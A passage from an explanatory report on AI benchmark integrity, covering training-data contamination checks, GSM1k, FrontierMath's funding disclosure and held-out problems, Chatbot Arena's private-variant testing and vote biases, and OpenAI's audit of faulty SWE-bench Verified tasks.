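Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's exam scores on all questions with its scores on the questions that had no overlap. Excluding the overlapping questions generally changed the scores little and raised them about as often as it lowered them, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

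A search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also look for text with similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of whether two tasks were the same. But these checks require access to the training data, which most companies don't publish.

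Benchmark authors can put a marker string, a unique run of random characters, in every file. Developers can then discard any document containing the marker from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete the string. This method depends on developers' cooperation and fails when someone copies a question without the marker. A model that can complete the string may also have been trained on a page that contained the marker but no questions.

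Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can check for leaked questions by giving the model the first half of a test question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. The result is hard to interpret if the first half makes the ending easy to guess. "Benchleaking Is Accelerating" reports a stricter check on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original text of one programming problem.

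The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its answer. By this rule, 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had leaked into ERNIE, as had 34.6% of the main version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 0.8% and zero.

They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The recalculated scores are too low as estimates of ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. ERNIE therefore got about 86% of the unleaked questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The leak may have added only a few points to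 its original score, unless ERNIE had also memorised questions that it didn't recite.

A model may have trained on test questions even if it doesn't reproduce them word for word. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning after contamination helps hide the evidence of it. Its results for two detection methods are less clear. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one method's score fell from 55.8 to 52.9 after reinforcement learning, while the other's rose from 52.8 to 54.7. Neither method was much better than guessing even before this.

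### GSM1k: a new test to match an old one

Another approach is to write a new test of the same kind and compare the scores. OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 math problems, in 2021. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took the idea from the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues had built. They worked at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, and made their new test, GSM1k, like this:

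1. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps. They used no language models.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer. If their answer differed from the writer's, the researchers discarded the problem. This step and a quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375.
3. The researchers dropped another 170 problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

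They also checked that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two old models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The models with the largest drops scored about eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new test in almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Scores for the strongest models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all.

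For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between its scores on the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An eight-point drop is far too large to be chance, but a single model could drop two or three points by chance. A consistent drop across a whole model family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the strongest models' small drops. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that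 model alone. A small drop also doesn't show that a model's training data were clean, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided gains at most five points from memorising them all.

Leaked questions didn't explain all of the overfitting. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. The correlation between this probability and the drop in score was only 0.36. The models with the lowest and highest probabilities were two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22b, and they overfitted by similar amounts. According to their developers, the open Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems, but they hardly overfitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data similar to the benchmark, or had chosen between versions of a model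 by their GSM8K scores.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such preparation matters. They don't consider it cheating, because developers who want a model to answer questions will naturally train it on questions and answers. But some developers do this much more than others, which makes their models hard to compare.

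They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. From about November 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the initial training data. To compare models from before and after that date, the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation.

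The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. In a separate experiment, they trained some of the older models on this material to create an artificial lead over copies not trained on it, then gave both groups the same extra training.

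| Comparison | Lead before equal preparation | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Prepared over unprepared older models, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Prepared over unprepared older models, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

None of the remaining leads was statistically significant. For a given amount of computation, most of the apparent progress on these tests had come from better preparation for them.

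Memorised questions could also have produced the newer models' lead on MMLU, so the researchers looked at two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. On these, testers normally count as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions in general, and had probably not just memorised MMLU.

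Giving each model the same preparation before testing makes comparisons between training methods fairer, but it requires retraining every model, which outsiders can seldom do with the leading commercial ones. It also measures how good a model could become with further training, so someone who wants to use a model as it is may reasonably prefer the one that has already had that training.

### Reworded GPQA questions in a German model

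In 2026 a government-funded German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Its developers deliberately included reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, in both languages. These made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. Other developers do much the same. This practice counts as training on the test task as long as the questions don't come from the test itself.

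In their July report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclose that people outside the project, whom they do not name, found reworded GPQA questions in the published dataset soon after its release. The developers checked their own records and confirmed the finding.

Most benchmarks come in separate parts for training and testing, and the developers' program selected the part labelled "train". GPQA has only a test set, but the website that hosts it labels that set "train" by default, so the program selected it too. The developers accept that they were responsible for checking this. When they examined the rest of the dataset, they found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

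They had seen no sign of the leak in the scores. During the second phase, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, the coding score rose by 18.3 points and the score on MMLU's science questions by nine, so the GPQA gain looked normal. Nobody knows how much of that gain came from the leaked questions.

The developers removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all the compared models and published a corrected dataset. They now check each benchmark against a list of its genuine training sets, which addresses the cause. They also search for overlapping text before training, but that would probably have missed reworded and translated questions like these. Their corrections don't include retraining the model, and they warn readers not to treat its scores on the four benchmarks as evidence of ability.

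Outsiders could find the mistake only because the consortium had published its data. Checking a company's scores is easier than checking its training. The research institute Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with those from its independent tests and found that most agreed closely. This is good evidence that developers rarely exaggerate their GPQA results, but Epoch AI used the same public questions, so a leak would have raised both scores. GPQA Diamond is now of little use for comparing the best models. The testing company Vals AI, whose *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, has stopped running it on new models.

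### FrontierMath: secret problems and an undisclosed sponsor

Unpublished questions cannot be copied from the web. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they held back a few problems in case the rest leaked.

Epoch AI went further with FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25%. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce points out that a new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared the same day and thanked OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly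 funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement even then.

The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Replying to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them. He also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. The project's leader then pointed out that this set did not exist yet, so it could not have been used to check o3's December score.

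Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the fullest account. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start.

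Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and published the results on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. The model scored about 10%, roughly 15 points below the 25% OpenAI had claimed. Chance can't explain that gap, which is about four times its standard error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, or that the choice of problems mattered, since OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The released model may also have differed from the one OpenAI tested. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

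The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. OpenAI promoted its higher score, but its December results also included a lower one that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana noted.

The held-out problems allow a more direct check, because a model that had trained on the answers to the other problems should do better on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the scores of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, on the two groups. Tier 4 is a separate set of the hardest problems.

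| | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch AI found neither difference significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. But the held-out sets are small, so a substantial advantage could go unnoticed. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the model's advantage on the problems with known solutions runs from about −5 to +25 points. OpenAI also has the text of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, and could in principle have worked out the missing solutions.

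### Errors in the secret problems

Secrecy also made the problems hard to check, because Epoch AI could not show OpenAI's problems to other people without written permission. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's page for the version released on 12 June, reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

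More outside readers might have found some of these errors sooner. But secrecy can't fully explain them, since physicists also found many faults in public benchmarks. Research-level problems are hard to write and check, and until recently few models were good enough for their disagreement with an answer key to be a useful sign of an error in the key.

In September 2026, about three months after Tier 4 was corrected, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it, which is consistent with solving 40 of its 41 private problems. On 22 September, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI.

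If OpenAI's access had not changed, leaked solutions could not explain a score this high. Epoch AI had held out 20 Tier 4 problems and removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the held-out problems remained. A model that missed only one problem in the tier must have solved at least 12 of those.

Epoch AI began testing models on unsolved problems in January 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra's result, and added another set, FrontierMath Erdős, on 1 September, according to its *AI in math*. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the newer set, which has 68 open questions from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per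 problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The test is still too hard to distinguish between most models, and once someone publishes a solution, that problem becomes as vulnerable to leakage as any other.

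## Chatbot Arena: private testing and selective reporting

A benchmark can also avoid leaked questions by having no fixed questions. In May 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask two language models a question and vote for the better answer. Its ranking became one of the most closely watched in AI. In 2025 critics showed that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only one score. By then the project was turning into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

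### How votes become a ranking

According to its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), LMArena created the site partly because users bring new questions every day. Votes also work for requests that multiple-choice tests leave out because they have no single right answer, such as drafting a letter.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the models' names. Each contest is called a battle.

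Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents. The site first used Elo ratings, as in chess, and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site then converts them into ratings R on a scale like that of chess, on which

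P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Leaving ties aside, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles, while a ten-point lead should give it only 51.4%.

The method can compare two models even if no user has voted between them, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that users keep asking similar kinds of questions.

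### Votes for long answers

In August 2024 many users wondered why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, thought voters might be rewarding long and neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the term is based on

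(length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes 20 extra words count for more when both answers are short. The value is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words. The statistical model then estimates how much of each win to credit to style and how much to the language model itself.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, about eight times the next largest coefficient, which was for bulleted and numbered lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped from sixth place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

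LMSYS warned that the adjustment could also remove some real quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and more useful, and votes alone can't show whether the voter liked its length or its usefulness. The adjustment also covers only measured features, which did not include a flattering tone.

The organisers have since found other biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one new type of battle, which interrupts an ordinary chat, voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases the same way it corrected for length.

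### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. A version of one of these models, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had released a different version.

Chatbot Arena's organisers complained that Meta had not made it clear enough that the ranked model, labelled "Experimental", was a version tuned to win people's votes. They published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their policy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

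The error was to treat the experimental model's score as a measure of the model people could download. As far as anyone has shown, the votes were genuine and people did prefer the experimental model's answers, so more votes would not have corrected its score.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The episode drew attention to a wider practice in which developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, see the results, and withdraw any they didn't want to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in surprisingly few battles.

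*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted private tests using about 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. It found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from universities. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS no longer names Meta in its abstract, but describes one developer that tested 27 variants and then released one that ranked second. Chatbot Arena's organisers allowed developers to test many variants, whereas Baidu had needed extra accounts to get around ImageNet's limit on submissions.

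Singh and colleagues also found that the site did not show all models equally often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Developers can collect the questions their models receive, so these differences also affected how much data each developer got. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

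The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models included only 47. This happened to 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if users' questions change afterwards. The share of questions in Russian rose from about 1% in April 2023 to nearly 16% in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but retired before the rise could not have benefited from it. When Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but not how large it was on the real site. The organisers had considered the problem in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), when a retired version of GPT-4 had a suspiciously high rating. They brought the model back, and it still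 did well in about 1,000 new votes.

Finally, Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data could help a developer do better on the site. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying the share of Arena data in the final stage. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

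| Arena data in final training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. The training made the model better at the sort of question Arena's users ask, but not more knowledgeable. Also, 7.3% of the questions users asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

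### Choosing the best of ten equal models

Private testing would raise a developer's score even if all its variants were equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of ten points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring copy would on average appear about 15 points too strong. Its rating would then imply that it wins 52% of battles against an equal opponent.

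The luck is only in the votes that users have already cast. If the developer releases the best copy and the site adds new votes to the old ones, the excess shrinks as the old votes become a smaller share of the total:

| Identical copies tested | Expected excess at release | After as many new votes as old | After nine times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 | 1.5 |
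| 27 | 20 points | 10 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 | 2.2 |

Real variants differ in their true ratings. If those ratings also have a standard deviation of ten points, the best-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average. Around half of that lead is luck and will fade with new votes, while the rest is a real advantage with Arena's voters and will remain in new votes from the same kind of people. The advantage may come from better answers or from longer and more agreeable ones.

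Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can process images, to the live Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points to either side, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

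### The organisers' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted some recommendations and disputed most of the main claims. Its strongest point concerns the size of the selection effect. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in another it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the first. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. With that many votes the standard error is about six points, and the method used for the table above gives an effect of 14 points. LMArena's figure is therefore plausible, whereas luck alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 100 points.

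LMArena added that the bias quickly disappears as new users vote. This is true of the part due to luck, but a model's score is most inflated at launch, when it probably gets the most attention. New votes also don't remove the gain from choosing the variant that best suits the voters. LMArena considers that gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, but this holds only if the voters want what other users need.

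LMArena answered that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal performance. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' argument, because if two equal models can get different scores by chance, a developer who may publish either score will choose the higher one.

The dispute over open models' share of activity on LMArena's site was mostly a misunderstanding. LMArena thought its critics had put the share at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Adding the critics' 29.7% for open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

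LMArena also denied favouring large companies or having a secret policy. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. Small laboratories may therefore not have known that they could, though nobody has shown that LMArena turned any of them away.

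The charge of unequal sampling stands, because LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. This is sensible for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more data. The training experiment's 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which, as LMArena pointed out, has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain in actual votes is unknown.

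In their first public answer, the organisers stressed that they published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that this rule allows a company to pick its best result and hide the rest. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants tested and all their scores.

### What the rules require now

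Singh and colleagues had recommended five changes: publishing every score, limiting the number of private variants, retiring open and proprietary models at equal rates, fairer sampling, and a full list of retired models. The organisers adopted the last and moved some way on sampling, but they still allow developers to test many variants and keep the scores private. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which compare with those of May 2025 as follows:

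| | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scores of unreleased variants | Private | Private |
| Warning beside the score | "Provisional" if the developer tested more than ten variants at once, until 2,000 new votes | "Preliminary" after any anonymous test, until "enough" new votes |
| Proof that the tested and released models match | No stated rule | Written confirmation if the score appears before release |
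| Sampling of public models | More often if new or in the top ten | Usually equal, with adjustments |
| Retired models | Public list from June | Public list |
| Vote data behind the ranking | All of it, from July | "A fraction" of the data collected |

Under the 2026 rules, Arena removes a model from the ranking if the released version turns out to differ from the one it tested, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. The warning label now covers more models, but it doesn't show whether a developer tested two variants or 40. Counting only votes cast after release would immediately remove the boost from picking a variant that scored well by luck. Arena made a similar correction in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only that month's votes.

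Arena has become less open with its data. LMArena had promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promised to share only a fraction of them. It also guaranteed that at least 20% of battles would involve only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

Some less visible changes may have helped more. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July 2025 the site began giving less weight to battles between models that meet often. This limits the effect of unequal sampling on scores, but not on who gets the data. The change also widened the confidence intervals, so more models count as tied. The organisers now filter out excess copies of very common questions, which removes about 10% of votes, and discard votes from users whose choices look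 arbitrary.

### A ranking run by a company

In May 2025, a month after "The Leaderboard Illusion" appeared, the company behind Chatbot Arena raised $100 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By October 2026, investors valued it at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Arena's income comes from a paid evaluation service that it introduced in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay according to how much they use the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The investment research firm Sacra says that developers can use the service to test unreleased versions of their models on the same platform that produces the public ranking.

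Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks, and it now sells private testing, which its critics wanted to restrict. A strict limit on variants, or a rule that every score must be public, could reduce its revenue. But developers pay partly because people trust the ranking, and a scandal over favouritism would damage that trust. There is no public evidence that paying customers get better scores, but outsiders would find this harder to check than in 2025 because only part of the data is available.

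### The ranking in November 2026

Google's models held the first three places in the third week of November 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,513. Meta's Muse Wonder is fourth with 1,511, and Claude Fable 5.2 is seventh with 1,503.

These gaps are small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Carbon would beat Argon in 51% of battles and Claude Fable 5.2 in 53%. Two points separate seventh place from tenth, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. In September, IT之家 listed an error margin of five points for a model with more than 27,000 votes, and new models have far fewer votes. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each position to indicate which models are statistically tied.

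Readers can easily ignore the range. In April the bank MUFG published *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), which lists the models in order. The choice of test also affects the ranking. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, compares Arena's ranking with one based on standardised tests and finds that OpenAI's models do better on the tests than in the votes. Both results can be right, because voters judge whether they like an answer and often can't check whether it is correct.

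Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by signs of success or failure in users' real sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes another method, which uses models trained on past votes as judges. A developer could tune a model to score well with these judges, much as translation systems were tuned to score well on COMET.

Arena has already had to correct its agent ranking. One of the ranking's scores, for "steerability", measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The more mistakes a model made, the more chances it had to earn credit, and a model that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena announced the fault itself on 30 September and changed the score to count every response it could judge.

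## SWE-bench: coding tests adopted, audited and abandoned

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. It checks each fix by running the program, whereas Arena relies on voters who often can't check whether an answer is correct. OpenAI promoted two versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and abandoned each after auditing it and finding many faulty tasks.

### How an old bug report becomes a test

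SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A report of a fault in a project is called an issue. The programmer who fixes it submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually some new tests to show that the fix works. SWE-bench turns this record into a task:

1. The benchmark's builders pick an issue that the project has already fixed, and restore the code to its state just before the fix.
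2. They give the AI system the text of the issue and the old code. The original fix, called the reference solution, stays hidden along with its tests.
3. The system returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks that the fault is gone. The other group passed both before and after, so it checks that nothing else has broken.
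5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that the full set has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. Of these, 850 (37%) come from the web framework Django.

The method takes little work because the projects' programmers have already written the problems, the solutions and the tests. But they wrote each test to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to make it accept other correct fixes. Most of the faults auditors later found result from this.

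Hardly anyone noticed SWE-bench at first. It became the industry standard only after the startup Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent for programming, according to the notes to *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, a podcast interview with SWE-bench co-creator John Yang.

### Why OpenAI made a cleaner version

OpenAI had a safety reason to want an accurate score. It tracks how well its models can act on their own as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that completing software tasks autonomously was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level. A benchmark that rejected correct solutions could make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

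OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers independently checking each one. They looked for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague, and tests that failed because of the computer's setup. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024.

Developers soon put the score in nearly every announcement of a coding model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by Communications of the ACM, describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

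By early 2026 the leading scores were too close to rank. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and at that level a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 public submissions and found that none of 29 pairs of leading entries differed by more than chance could explain.

### The audit of February 2026

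OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes what it did. Its model o3 attempted every task 64 times, and the audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

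| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand a detail that the solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct solution. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue asked for these to show the types that programmers note in their code, such as "a : String" for a value that should be text. The programmer who fixed the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but its name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make the diagrams as requested and still fail, because without a function of that name the test file stops with an error before any test runs.

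The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a exactly, as in the issue's example of a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. A model can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request fixed three issues at once, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task describes only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

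The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and faulty tasks are bound to be common among those. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must be possible to pass, though some may be too easy.

### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so any higher score must include passes on tasks that experts judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

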